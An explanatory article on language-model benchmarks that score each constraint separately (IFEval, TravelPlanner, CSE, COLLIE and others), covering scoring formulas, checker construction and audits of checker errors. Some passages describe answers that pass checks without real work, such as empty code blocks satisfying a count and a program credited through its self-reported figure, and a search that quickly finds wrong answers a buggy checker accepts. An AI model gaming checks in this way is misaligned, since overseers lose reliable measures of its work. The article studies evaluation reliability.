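# Benchmarks that check each constraint separately: design, scoring and use in improving language models

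## What it means to check each constraint separately

A benchmark for a language model is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Many tasks have several requirements. For example, an essay might have a word limit and a banned word, or a trip might have a budget and no flights. Some benchmarks give the whole answer a single verdict, while others test each requirement separately, usually with a small program, and record every result. A constraint is one requirement that can be judged met or unmet by itself, and a checker is a program that judges one constraint. Benchmark granularity is how finely a benchmark divides its verdict, whether into one score overall, one per task, or one per constraint.

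Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gives a sample prompt with four constraints. The model must write a short essay about renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, contains no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Suppose a model returns this invented answer:

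> Wind and solar plants burn no coal. That cuts carbon.
>
> A calm day stops a wind farm. Gas fills that gap today.
>
> Storage can fix this. It is not costly.

The answer is a weak essay, but it meets three of the four constraints. It breaks only the ban on "e", in a single word, "storage". The table compares it with two other possible answers.

| Answer | No "e" | Paragraphs | Word length | Required words | Share met | Pass/fail |
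|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The essay above | unmet | met | met | met | 3/4 | fail |
| An essay that avoids "e" but omits "carbon" | met | met | met | unmet | 3/4 | fail |
| An essay that breaks every rule | unmet | unmet | unmet | unmet | 0/4 | fail |

A pass/fail result shows whether the essay is acceptable to a user who needs all four constraints met, but it doesn't distinguish between the three answers, which all fail. The share of constraints met separates the near misses from the much worse answer, but it is the same for the top two rows, which need different corrections. Only the list of verdicts shows what to fix. The list also determines the share and the pass/fail result, but they usually don't determine the list, because four constraints allow sixteen different lists, five shares and two pass/fail results.

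Even the list doesn't show how badly a text missed a constraint, since one stray "e" and fifty are both marked "unmet". Vasileva's checkers therefore also return a number between 0 and 1 for closeness, so 48 words against a target of 50 scores about 0.96 but still fails. The list also depends on how the benchmark's designer divided the constraints. The paragraph constraint above combines a number of paragraphs with a minimum length for each, and if it were split in two, the same essay would score 4/5 instead of 3/4. None of the four checks measures quality or even relevance to the topic, so a text about accountancy that mentioned solar, carbon and wind could pass them all.

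Over a whole benchmark, the single answers add up to two rates. The constraint pass rate is the share of all individual constraints that the answers meet. The all-pass rate is the share of answers that meet every one of their constraints. For *m* prompts with *k* constraints each, and with $s_{ij}$ equal to 1 if answer *i* meets constraint *j* and 0 otherwise, Vasileva's formulas are:

$$\text{constraint pass rate} = \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{all-pass rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij}$$

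The product in the second formula is 1 only if every factor is 1, so an answer that fails even one constraint contributes 0. If each prompt has only one constraint, the two rates are equal.

### IFEval: two ways to count, two ways to check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known early benchmark of this type. It uses "verifiable instructions", which a simple, deterministic program can check. A request for 450 to 500 words qualifies, but "write with a funny tone" does not, because readers disagree about what is funny. The benchmark covers 25 kinds of instruction, including required and forbidden keywords, the language of the response, counts of words or sentences, a postscript, JSON output, all capitals and a ban on commas.

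The benchmark has 541 prompts, each with at least one such instruction. To write them, the team appended one to three random instructions to a base prompt, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, and then reviewed every prompt by hand. They reworded the prompts because a high score might otherwise show only that a model can handle one particular phrasing.

IFEval reports two kinds of accuracy, each with a strict and a loose check, which gives four scores. Instruction-level accuracy is a constraint pass rate, the percentage of all instructions that the model followed. Prompt-level accuracy is an all-pass rate, the percentage of prompts for which the model followed every instruction.

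Under the strict rule, the checker looks at the response exactly as the model wrote it. This causes some false rejections, where the checker fails an answer that meets the constraint. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type prevent a match, and the checker fails an email that most people would accept.

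The loose rule repeats the check on altered copies of the response. The possible alterations are removing the asterisks, removing the first line (to get rid of openers like "Sure, here it is:") and removing the last line. All combinations of these, plus the original, make eight versions, and the instruction counts as followed if any of them passes. Since the original is one of the eight, a loose score can never be lower than the strict one.

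The loose rule can cause false acceptance, where a checker passes an answer that breaks the constraint. If the limit is 100 words and a response has 110, with 15 in the last line, the loose rule drops that line, counts 95 and accepts. Similarly, an otherwise comma-free response that opens with "Sure, here it is:" breaks a ban on commas, but the loose rule removes that line and accepts the rest. The prompt-level version also picks the best copy for each instruction separately, so a response can pass a word limit with its first line removed and a title requirement with that line restored, even though no single version of the text does both. Zhou and colleagues recognised the general risk of false acceptance and offered the loose scores as a complement to the strict ones. They also conceded that very few instructions are fully checkable, since edge cases always turn up.

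Their original results are now history, but they show how the four numbers relate:

| Model (2023) | Prompt-level, strict | Instruction-level, strict | Prompt-level, loose | Instruction-level, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.9% | 83.6% | 79.3% | 85.4% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 43.1% | 55.8% | 47.0% | 59.1% |

For both models the choice of what to count moved the score more than the choice of strict or loose checking did.

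### TravelPlanner: constraints in families

A travel plan must meet some requirements that travelers don't state, such as having a hotel in the city where they will spend the night. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) checks these requirements as well as the stated ones and scores the two groups separately. The benchmark has 1,225 queries for trips of three, five or seven days, and a closed database of nearly four million records on flights, restaurants, hotels and attractions. The model either looks up what it needs with search tools or, in the sole-planning mode, receives the information in advance and only has to plan.

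The eight commonsense constraints are requirements the user doesn't state. Everything in the plan must exist in the database; no key detail can be missing; each day's activities must be in that day's city; the route must be reasonable; restaurants must not repeat; attractions must not repeat; the means of transport must not conflict (for example, driving one's own car and also flying); and each stay must meet the lodging's minimum number of nights. The hard, or binding, constraints are whatever the user asks for. The five kinds are budget, room rules, room type, cuisine and transport. An easy query has only a budget, while the most demanding queries have three hard constraints.

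Scoring starts with the delivery rate, the share of queries for which the model hands in a finished plan at all. A model that gets stuck in a loop or uses up its 30 steps has delivered nothing. Then come two rates for each family. With *P* for the set of plans and $C_p$ for the constraints of that family that apply to plan *p*:

$$\text{micro pass rate} = \frac{\sum_{p\in P}\sum_{c\in C_p}\mathbf{1}[p \text{ meets } c]}{\sum_{p\in P}|C_p|} \qquad\qquad \text{macro pass rate} = \frac{\sum_{p\in P}\mathbf{1}[p \text{ meets all of } C_p]}{|P|}$$

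The bold 1 equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The micro rate is a constraint pass rate. The macro rate is an all-pass rate only within its family, so a plan can count as a success on the hard constraints even if it uses the same restaurant every night. Only the final pass rate, the share of plans that meet every constraint in both families, is an all-pass rate for the whole task.

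The 2024 scores, again as history, show how far apart these numbers can lie. GPT-4-Turbo in sole-planning mode delivered a plan for all 1,000 test queries. It met 80.6% of the commonsense constraints, yet only 15.2% of its plans met all eight. On the hard constraints the micro and macro rates were 44.3% and 23.1%. The final pass rate was 4.4%, and it fell to 0.6% when the model had to find the information itself. (About a year later Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, reached 100% with a search method.)

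The separate verdicts explain much of this. GPT-4-Turbo never repeated an attraction and almost always chose a reasonable route, but it respected the minimum stay in only about a third of its plans. The model Xie and colleagues tested was close to perfect on some constraints and poor on one or two, rather than fairly good at all of them, as its 80.6% average might suggest. Because a plan had to satisfy all eight constraints, those one or two were enough to make most plans fail.

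### The same two rates under other names

Papers use different names for the two rates, and sometimes they also calculate them differently. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 1,000 desktop-software tasks with about seven checks each. It reports a success rate, which is an all-pass rate, and an average reward, which is similar to a constraint pass rate. The average reward is the share of checks met in each task, averaged over tasks, whereas IFEval and TravelPlanner pool all the constraints before calculating the rate. If a model passes a task with one check and fails all nine checks of another, the average of shares is 50% and the pooled rate is 10%.

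| Work | Constraint pass rate | All-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues (IFEval) | instruction-level accuracy | prompt-level accuracy |
| Xie and colleagues (TravelPlanner) | micro pass rate, by family | macro pass rate, by family; final pass rate, overall |
| Vasileva | marginal CSR | strict CSR |
| Wei and colleagues | average reward (a mean of per-task shares) | success rate |

A benchmark can also check every constraint separately but score each task as a whole. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) gives models 200 optimization problems from areas such as vehicle routing and shift scheduling. Its program returns a verdict on every constraint and a readable message for each violation, but the feasibility score gives no partial credit, so a schedule with one violation scores the same as one that violates every constraint. *R-ConstraintBench* (2025), also about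 scheduling, uses a program that sorts violations into four types, which gives more detail than one verdict per task but less than one per constraint. A benchmark described as fine-grained may therefore be fine-grained in its checking but not in its published score.

### Code or a model as the judge

A program can count words, but checking a criterion like "be persuasive" with code is much harder, so many benchmarks use a second language model to judge such criteria. Benchmarks often combine the two methods. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) uses code to check the constraints on format, vocabulary and syntax, and GPT-4o-mini to grade the semantic and legal ones from 1 to 10, one constraint at a time. Either method can produce a separate verdict for each constraint, but the two differ in how far their verdicts can be trusted.

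Wei and colleagues gave code checkers and a language-model judge the same checklist for 120 completed desktop tasks, then compared their verdicts with human ones. On single items, the code agreed with the humans 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%. On whole tasks, the code agreed in 113 cases and the judge in 95. The gap grew from about five percentage points to fifteen because one wrong item verdict is enough to flip the result for a task. The judge worked from screenshots, where some errors are hard to see. For example, two entries typed into one spreadsheet cell look much like two entries in neighboring cells. A model that reads plain text may do better.

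In *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, the model judge agreed with human reviewers on 89.4% of 480 checklist items. It was too lenient when an agent's final report acknowledged a constraint that the agent had not acted on. Even so, ranking the tested systems by the human labels on those items gave almost the same order as the judge's full ranking. A judge with that error rate may be good enough for comparing systems but unreliable for deciding whether a particular answer is right. Vasileva avoids model judges for another reason: when an answer must meet many constraints at once, the judge may be unreliable in the same cases where the tested models fail most.

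Code can't check every constraint. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), a study of models that develop proposals over several turns, only 104 of 234 hard constraints included a number that a program could test. Wei and colleagues set aside 17 tasks for a similar reason. In a drawing program, for instance, code could find an arrow but could not reliably tell whether it joined the right two boxes. A benchmark that includes only constraints code can check is therefore more reliable, but it covers less of what people ask for.

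TravelPlanner uses both a language model and code to check plans. The tested models write their plans in prose, but the checking scripts need structured data, so GPT-4-Turbo first extracts the flights, meals and hotels. The scripts then check each constraint, but an extraction error can make a plan appear to break a constraint it meets.

### Checking constraints or matching one answer

A program can also score an answer by comparing it with a stored solution, which is automatic and deterministic but does not check constraints. *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) scores trips, meetings and calendar appointments this way. A program extracts the dates, places and times from the model's answer and requires all of them to match one reference plan. The team added constraints to the calendar tasks so that each task would have only one solution. When a task does have only one, matching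 the reference plan gives the same result as checking the constraints.

Comparing answers with a single reference solution fails in one published example. Harold and Patrick need to meet for half an hour on Monday between 9:00 and 17:00. Harold is free all day, and Patrick's meetings leave six half-hour slots, starting at 9:30, 10:00, 12:00, 13:30, 14:30 and 16:30. The prompt asks only for a time that suits everyone, but the reference solution is 9:30 to 10:00. A model that proposes noon therefore scores zero despite meeting every constraint in the prompt. Another example from the same paper asks for the earliest available time. A single reference is fair there because only one slot meets that constraint.

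A checker for Harold and Patrick would test whether the meeting lasts half an hour, falls within working hours and avoids Patrick's appointments. It would accept all six slots. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that checks answers to these same calendar tasks for clashes with any attendee's schedule.

Other benchmarks handle multiple solutions differently. In *BeyondBench* (2025), the program lists every valid solution in advance and accepts any of them. Tso and colleagues compare only the value of the objective. They count a feasible plan as optimal if it comes within 0.1% of the best value a solver could prove. *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), a planning benchmark in Bangla, adds tie-breaking rules to the prompt so that only one answer is correct. This is fair because the model can read the rules, but an optimal plan that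 loses only on a tie-break lands in the same "wrong plan" category as one that ignores travel time. Telling the two apart took an audit of individual cases.

Besides scoring answers, a checker can trigger another attempt when it rejects one. Resampling draws new answers to the same prompt, without giving the model feedback, until a checker accepts one; Lee and colleagues allow up to 800 draws. A repair loop returns the answer to the model with feedback on what failed and asks for a corrected version, as Gundawar and colleagues do for up to ten rounds. A sound checker never accepts a wrong answer, so if every constraint has a sound checker, any answer that either procedure accepts is correct.

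A sound check never passes a response that violates its constraint, but it can still reject valid responses. IFEval's loose rule is unsound because it can pass a response that is over the word limit. Requiring an exact match with a valid reference plan is sound, but it rejects five of the six times at which Harold and Patrick could meet.

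## How prompts and checkers are built, and how often checkers are wrong

To build a benchmark that checks each constraint separately, a designer chooses the kinds of constraint and the range of values for each, combines them into prompts, removes the combinations that no answer could satisfy, writes a checker for each constraint, and compares the checkers' results with human judgments. Vasileva describes most of these steps in detail for Constraint Saturation Evaluation (CSE), the source of the essay prompt in the previous section. CSE has 36 kinds of constraint and 4,527 prompts, each with one to twelve constraints.

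### Choosing the constraints

A candidate constraint had to pass three tests to enter CSE. First, a program had to be able to judge it using only the text of the answer and the constraint's settings. This test excluded "maintain formal tone throughout", factual accuracy, and a rule that each paragraph introduce a new argument. It also excluded a constraint on anagrams, because the checker would have needed a dictionary to determine which rearrangements of letters are English words.

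The second test was how well the candidate combined with the other constraints. One proposal required the word counts of successive sentences to follow a Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. This fixes the number, length and order of the sentences, so it always conflicted with two other constraints, and with six more at some settings. Vasileva replaced it with a looser rule that each sentence must have more words than the previous two combined. The new rule always conflicted with one constraint, and with three more at some settings.

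Third, Vasileva tested each candidate constraint on its own with three models and adjusted its settings, aiming for a pass rate between 20% and 80%. Vasileva excluded candidates that stayed below 5% or above 95%. One excluded candidate asked for alternating short and long words. No model met any of the three versions tried, because short words far outnumber long ones in English. A constraint that models always fail would make every prompt containing it fail, whatever the model did with the rest.

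The settings then stayed the same regardless of how many constraints a prompt had. For example, word-count targets lie between 40 and 60, and a banned letter is one of the fifth to fifteenth most common in English. (The sample essay prompt bans "e", which falls outside that range.) If prompts with more constraints also had stricter settings, either difference could explain a lower score.

Each checker returns a verdict and the closeness score described earlier, and the two can differ greatly. For the rule that no word may appear twice, the average closeness score was 78.6%, but only 28.4% of answers followed the rule. One repeated word is enough to break it, but even a few barely lower the score.

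### Combining them and rejecting impossible prompts

To make a prompt with four constraints, CSE's generator picks four of the 36 kinds, draws a value for each, shuffles their order and passes the result to a compatibility checker. If the checker finds a conflict, the generator discards the combination and draws another.

Some pairs of constraints always conflict, such as a ban on digits and a requirement to include numbers written as digits. Others conflict only at certain values, as when a required word contains a banned letter. Checking pairs also misses some conflicts among three or more constraints. For example, a prompt might ask for exactly 50 words, exactly six sentences, and at least ten words per sentence. Any two of these can be met together, but all three can't, because six sentences of at least ten words need at least 60 words.

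CSE has a few rules to prevent checking errors. For example, it never combines the constraint that asks for a numbered list with the one that asks for a fixed count of whole numbers in the answer, because the checker counts the "1." and "2." at the start of each item and a reader might not.

The share of rejected combinations rises steeply with the number of constraints. Vasileva estimated it from 200,000 random combinations at each size:

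| Constraints per prompt | Possible combinations | Rejected | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58,905 | about 32% | about 40,000 |
| 6 | 1.9 million | about 61% | about 751,000 |
| 8 | 30 million | about 82% | about 5.3 million |
| 10 | 254 million | about 94% | about 16 million |
| 12 | 1.25 billion | about 98% | about 24 million |

Many prompts are possible even at twelve constraints, but the mix of constraints in them changes. For instance, the numbered list can never appear with the bulleted list or with three of the four numerical constraints. If the generator adds three other constraints at random from the remaining 35, it avoids all four conflicts 69% of the time. If it adds eleven, it avoids them only 20% of the time. Combinations that include a conflict-free constraint are excluded far less often, only when they also contain the numbered list and one of the four constraints it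 conflicts with. So, counting only these four rules, the numbered list would be about 70% as common as a conflict-free constraint in prompts of four, and about 27% as common in prompts of twelve. Prompts with many constraints therefore have a larger share of undemanding constraints, such as a single forbidden word, and a smaller share that dictate the form of the whole answer.

This could distort a comparison between short and long prompts. Vasileva measured each constraint's difficulty by how often models met it when it appeared alone, and found no significant difference in average difficulty between prompt sizes (p = 0.96), so a simple bias towards easy or hard constraints is unlikely. The mixes could still differ in another way, because some of CSE's constraints become harder to meet than others when more constraints are added.

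Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, made the opposite choice. They combine up to 20 of 22 instructions at random and keep the impossible combinations, arguing that nobody screens real prompts. This keeps the mix of instructions even at every prompt size but lowers the best possible score. Of the 231 pairs of instructions, 15 are logically impossible, and nine of those include the instruction to output JSON (a strict data format). A 20-instruction prompt contains about 12 of the 15 impossible pairs on average. No model could reach a constraint pass rate of 100% on such prompts, so part of the decline in scores is due to the prompts themselves. They do separate the impossible pairs from the rest when they study which instructions interfere with each other.

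CSE also includes 444 deliberately impossible prompts, to find out which constraint a model violates when it can't meet them all. Each contains a provable contradiction. One prompt requires the last word of every sentence to be the first word of the next but also forbids repeating any word, which rules out every answer longer than one sentence. (One appendix gives the number of impossible prompts as 57, but Vasileva reports 55,645 checks for them across 15 models, which would mean 65 constraints per prompt. With 444 prompts, the average is about eight.)

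### Grammars and templates

For each kind of constraint in CSE, as in IFEval, a person wrote a sentence with blanks and a separate function to check it. The alternative is a formal grammar: a small set of parts, rules for joining them, and one program that can check anything the rules produce.

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COLLIE*, build every constraint from two basic forms. A count constraint limits how often something occurs, and a position constraint says what must stand at a given place. A request for a ten-word sentence whose third word is "soft" and whose last word is "math" becomes:

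$$\text{count}(\xi, \text{word}) = 10 \;\wedge\; \text{pos}(\xi, \text{word}, 3) = \text{soft} \;\wedge\; \text{pos}(\xi, \text{word}, -1) = \text{math}$$

Here ξ is the model's text, ∧ means "and", and −1 marks the last position. Positions can nest, so a constraint can refer to the last sentence of the third paragraph. The grammar also allows "or". A correct answer to an "or" constraint can leave one part unmet, and a constraint pass rate would penalize it. The 13 constraint structures in the published dataset use only "and".

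COLLIE avoids impossible prompts by taking constraint values from existing text. Yao and colleagues first choose a structure without values, such as a sentence of *x* words whose third word is *y*. A program then searches Wikipedia, news articles and Project Gutenberg books for a passage that fits and copies the values from it. That passage meets all the constraints together, so the designers don't need a list of conflicts. The method also avoids requests that are possible but absurd, such as a sentence of 1,928 words. Its main drawback is limited flexibility, since the dataset's 2,080 instances use only 13 structures and the text can't supply every value. For a ban on certain words, the designers had to provide the candidates themselves ("the", "and", "of").

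*LexInstructEval* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a grammar with more levels, from the whole answer down to single letters and punctuation marks. Every constraint has three parts: a path to the relevant text, a relation, and a value. For example, if the last sentence of the third paragraph may have at most twelve words, the path leads to paragraph 3, then to its last sentence, then to that sentence's word count. The relation is ≤ and the value is 12. The checker follows the path one step at a time and compares the result with the value. If a rule covers every paragraph, an answer that breaks it in even one paragraph fails that rule.

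The grammar forbids meaningless constraints, such as asking whether a sentence's text is greater than 5. Templates then turn each constraint into ordinary language, a model (Qwen3-235B) removes awkward or contradictory prompts, and human annotators review the rest. This leaves 2,475 prompts, about half in English and half in Chinese. The team built the two sets separately instead of translating one into the other. The filtering rules that Ren and colleagues describe apply to one constraint at a time, so the model and the annotators have to find any contradictions between constraints. In a test on 500 cases, the checker agreed with human experts 97% of the time, but this rate doesn't show how many of the roughly 15 disagreements were false acceptances and how many were false rejections.

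A grammar lets benchmark designers add constraints without writing new checking code, but only constraints that its parts can express. COLLIE's counts and positions can't describe CSE's logic puzzles or CSE's requirement that an answer contain correct sums. Designers have to write a separate function for each constraint of this kind.

With either method, the English wording has to match the code. In COLLIE's list of structures, one instruction requires words of "less than six characters", but the formula next to it permits six. This error may be only in the list, but if it were also in the dataset, the checker would accept six-letter words that the prompt forbids.

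Such mismatches become more likely when a model rewrites the prompts. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a model to turn IFEval's 541 prompts into groups of ten similar ones. Some changes affect only the wording, but others, such as replacing "at least 400 words" with "around 450 words", also require new checker settings. To catch errors, the team gave GPT-5-mini each new prompt and the code of its checking functions, and asked whether they matched. They tuned this review on 900 prompts with deliberate errors, and it caught 898 of them. They accepted that it would discard some good prompts, since a model can easily write more.

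GPT-5 passed all ten prompts in 78.4% of the finished groups. If the checkers judged those answers correctly, at least that share of the groups contains no impossible prompt. Dong and colleagues reasonably infer that most test cases are valid. For the other 21.6% of groups, the score alone doesn't show whether the failures came from GPT-5's mistakes or from faulty prompts or checkers.

### What audits of checkers have found

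Vasileva audited CSE's checkers twice. The first audit covered an earlier version with 30 kinds of constraint and examined all 55,962 failures. In 5,733 of them, or 10.2%, the checker's verdict was questionable. In nearly two-thirds of these cases, the model followed the rule, then broke it by adding a note about having followed it. For example, a text might avoid the letter "j" throughout, then end with a remark that it contains no "j". Whether this is a false rejection depends on whether the user wanted the remark.

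Most of the other cases were clearer. Checkers missed the first letter of a sentence when it followed asterisks for bold type, as they missed the postscript in IFEval, and they counted the periods in a numbered list as ends of sentences. Of the 189 logic puzzles, 106 had several solutions but the checker accepted only one, the same error as accepting only one of the times when Harold and Patrick could meet. Vasileva now asks models to mark off their final answer and scores only that part, which removes about 80% of the cases. Eight of the 30 checkers had no errors, and two had only arguable ones.

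The second audit was a spot check of 17 of the final 36 checkers. Claude Opus 4.6 rejudged samples of near misses (failures with a closeness score of at least 0.80), and Vasileva confirmed or dismissed each error it reported. Several of the problems came from code that many checkers share. The routine for splitting text into sentences also split tables and JSON, which caused 33% to 59% of the sampled near misses on sentence order. Another routine, which reads logic puzzle solutions, wrongly rejected 1,051 answers, or 19.2% of all failures on that constraint.

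These errors did not affect all models equally. The fault in the logic-puzzle routine depended on how a model laid out its answer, and correcting it would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's pass rate on that constraint from 15% to 59%. A faulty checker can therefore change the ranking of models as well as their scores. Vasileva corrected three of the four problems before the final analysis. The fourth, in a routine for reading numbered lists, remains. On one ordering task, about 27% of the sampled failures were responses that this routine had wrongly rejected.

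An audit of failures can only find false rejections, so Vasileva also looked for false acceptances among the answers that passed and found that some exploited loose wording. Of the answers that met a request for a certain number of code blocks, 82.4% contained empty blocks. The instruction didn't say the blocks needed content, although the benchmark's description of the checker does.

The impossible prompts also test the checkers, because an answer can pass two contradictory constraints only if at least one checker is wrong. No answer passed every constraint in any of the 444 prompts. This is evidence that the checkers didn't wrongly accept both sides of these particular contradictions, but it doesn't support Vasileva's broader conclusion that they are "airtight". The empty code blocks show that an answer can pass a check and still be useless.

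A pilot study led Anand and Chattaraj to ignore cosmetic differences, such as capital letters in headings or the choice of bullet symbol, which changed 8.0% of the verdicts. They then compared 19 checkers with about 500 human labels. Eighteen agreed with the humans every time, while the one that looks for at least two named sources agreed 80% of the time. They also found an error in the title-length check during this comparison and fixed it before scoring the stored answers again.

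This agreement is good, but the sample for each checker is small. If the labels were spread evenly, each checker had about 26, and a checker that matched all 26 could still have a true error rate of up to about 11% (at 95% confidence). Anand and Chattaraj acknowledge that the checkers still need a full validation with 100 labels each.

### Errors in checkers for software

More complicated answers leave more room for checker error. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which coding agents either restore old software that no longer runs or rebuild engineering and business software from a specification. Hidden programs check whether the result computes what it should. While building and auditing the 23 tasks, the team found 28 defects in these checkers. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect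 work. In all but one case, the team had first blamed the model.

They found some defects by solving each test case with the method the specification prescribes and measuring the error. In four cases the method couldn't reach the accuracy the checker required, so a model that followed the instructions would have failed. They found others by comparing the answers that failed. When three models produced identical foreign-currency figures and the reference differed, the cause was a scale factor that the specification never defined. However, agreement between models is only a reason to investigate. In another case four programs agreed on an area and the reference was still right, because the checker and the reference measured the area of a self-crossing shape differently.

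The two false acceptances were more serious. In the first, the pass mark was 90% of the cases, so a program could get full marks with 12 of 13 circuit designs correct, even when the checker had proved the thirteenth wrong. That tolerance makes sense for approximate measurements but not for proofs. In the second, a fluid dynamics task gave full marks to a program that did no simulation, because the checker used a figure the program reported about itself instead of calculating it from the program's output. Liu and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim that success on this task showed the models had written real solvers. They inspected the three best programs and found that they did contain real solvers, but the task hadn't required them.

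The total of 28 counts defects, not the share of verdicts that are wrong, so it can't show how often these checkers err. The ratio of 24 to two also needs caution, because audits that start from surprising failures will tend to find false rejections, whatever the true ratio. People notice when a strong model fails an easy task or several models fail in the same way, but they have no obvious reason to examine a wrong answer that passes, since it looks like a success.

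### Fuzz testing

Fuzz testing is a direct way to find false acceptance. The tester generates many answers known to be wrong, each with a particular kind of flaw, and counts how many the checker accepts. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied this method to checkers for arithmetic answers, structured commands that models send to software tools, and short programs. For each task, Ray wrote one checker with deliberate but realistic bugs and one strict checker, then ran both on the same ten random samples of answers.

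| Task | Wrong answers per sample | Accepted by the buggy checker | Accepted by the strict checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | 83.2% | 0% |
| Tool commands | 500 | 86.9% | 0% |
| Short programs | 100 | 55.7% | 0% |

Ray's experiment shows which repairs matter most. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut false acceptance in arithmetic from 83.3% to 23.3%. For tool commands, the largest improvement came from checking the values in the command as well as its structure, which cut false acceptance from 74.8% to 37.4%. These figures don't estimate how often checkers in use are wrong, because Ray planted the bugs and chose answers that would trigger them. The 0% for the strict checkers doesn't prove that they are sound, because it covers only the kinds of flaw that Ray thought to test.

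The errors are also easy to find by trial and error. A simple search drew answers from a fixed set, using only the buggy checker's accept or reject result as feedback. It found a wrong answer that the checker accepted within four attempts in all 100 trials, both for arithmetic and for tool commands. This matters when a system keeps drawing answers until one passes, or when a checker's result is used as a training reward.

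Ray also tested existing open-source checkers. One called math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong arithmetic answers. All ten mentioned the right value but didn't present it as a final answer as Ray's rules require, so whether they are wrong depends on what the prompt asked for. A stricter checker built on the mathematics library SymPy accepted none of the 60. Ray presents this as a trade-off because the stricter checker accepts a narrower range of formats. Both checkers accepted all 40 correct answers in this small test, but the stricter one might reject correct answers in other formats.

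A third result shows how a perfect score can mislead. The tool jsonschema, which checks the structure of data, accepted none of 80 wrong tool commands, but it couldn't read any of them. It would presumably have rejected correct commands in the same format too. A useful test of a checker therefore includes both right and wrong answers, and counts answers the checker couldn't read separately from those it judged.

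### Letting a model write the checkers

Writing and repairing checkers by hand takes time, so *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses a language model to do it. The method starts from answers already labeled right or wrong. The model writes several sets of short Python functions, and each set combines its functions' results to accept or reject an answer. The method then repeatedly picks a promising set and shows the model wrong answers that the set accepted and right answers that it rejected. The model diagnoses the faults and proposes up to three revised sets. After 20 rounds, the method keeps the best set found.

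To decide which set to improve next, the method gives each one a score:

$$\text{score} = F_1 + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log(1+T)}{1+t}} - \beta\,|V| + \gamma f$$

The first term, F1, measures how well the set's verdicts match the labels. It runs from 0 to 100%, and both false acceptance and false rejection lower it. The second term favors sets that the search has rarely tried. In it, *t* is the number of times the search has picked this set, and *T* is the total for all sets. The third term penalizes a large number of functions, |*V*|. In the last term, *f* is 1 if the set accepts more than half of the right answers and rejects more than half of the wrong ones, and 0 otherwise. This discourages sets that accept or reject nearly everything. The weights α, β and γ vary by task.

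The search often produces much better checkers than the model's first attempt. On IFBench, which has 300 prompts with kinds of constraint that IFEval lacks, the F1 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's checkers rose from 29.4 to 81.5. GPT-5.4's checkers reached only 42.6 on the same task, and Claude Haiku 4.5's checkers for programming answers stayed at 37.8. The final sets contain one to six functions. Models that could call these functions as tools while answering gained up to 17 percentage points in accuracy.

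Pezeshkpour and Hruschka report the best run after tuning the weights on the labeled answers, so these figures are probably optimistic. Using checkers on answers from a model they weren't developed on is a harder test. Gemini 3.1 Pro's checkers for IFBench still worked, with an F1 of 79.5. GPT-5.4's checkers for tool use fell from 85.1 to 49.7, the same score as GPT-5.4's first attempt, which suggests that they relied on features specific to the first model's answers rather than signs of a correct answer.

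Unlike the checkers in CSE or IFEval, each function provides evidence of whether the whole answer is right, and it need not correspond to any constraint in the prompt. A failed function may therefore not show which requirement the answer broke.

The method needs answers that have already been labeled. On IFBench the labels come from the benchmark's own evaluator, so the search is for a program that reproduces verdicts an existing system can already give. For requirements that code can't judge, people would have to supply the labels, and even then there may be no short program that matches them. Anand and Chattaraj's original list of 24 instructions included giving an analogy and giving a counterargument. A program can look for "on the other hand", but it can't tell whether a counterargument follows, so they left both instructions out of their tests.

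## What the mathematics says about separate and joint scores

Suppose a model answers 100 prompts, each with the same three constraints, and meets each constraint in 90 answers. The constraint pass rate is 90%, but the all-pass rate could be anything from 70% to 90%, depending on how much the failures overlap. If the same ten answers fail all three constraints, the other 90 meet all three. If no answer fails more than one constraint, 30 different answers contain a failure and only 70 meet all three.

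The same reasoning works for any number of constraints. Let $r_i$ be the separate pass rate of constraint *i*, meaning the share of answers that meet it, and let *J* be the all-pass rate. An answer that meets every constraint also meets constraint *i*, so *J* can't be larger than the smallest separate rate. For the lower limit, note that a share $1-r_i$ of the answers fails constraint *i*. The share that fails at least one constraint is at most the sum of these shares, and it is smaller if some answers fail more than one. With *k* constraints, this gives:

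$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i-(k-1)\Big)\ \le\ J\ \le\ \min_i r_i$$

If failures are independent, so that failing one constraint makes an answer neither more nor less likely to fail another, *J* is the product of the separate rates. For three constraints at 90% each, that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. This is close to the lower limit because independent failures rarely coincide at such rates: only 2.8% of answers would fail more than one constraint. The range widens quickly as constraints are added:

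| Constraints, each met in 90% of answers | Lowest all-pass rate | If independent | Highest all-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 72.9% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 59.0% | 90% |
| 8 | 20% | 43.0% | 90% |
| 12 | 0% | 28.2% | 90% |

To reach an all-pass rate of 90% on twelve independent constraints, a model would have to meet each of them 99.1% of the time.

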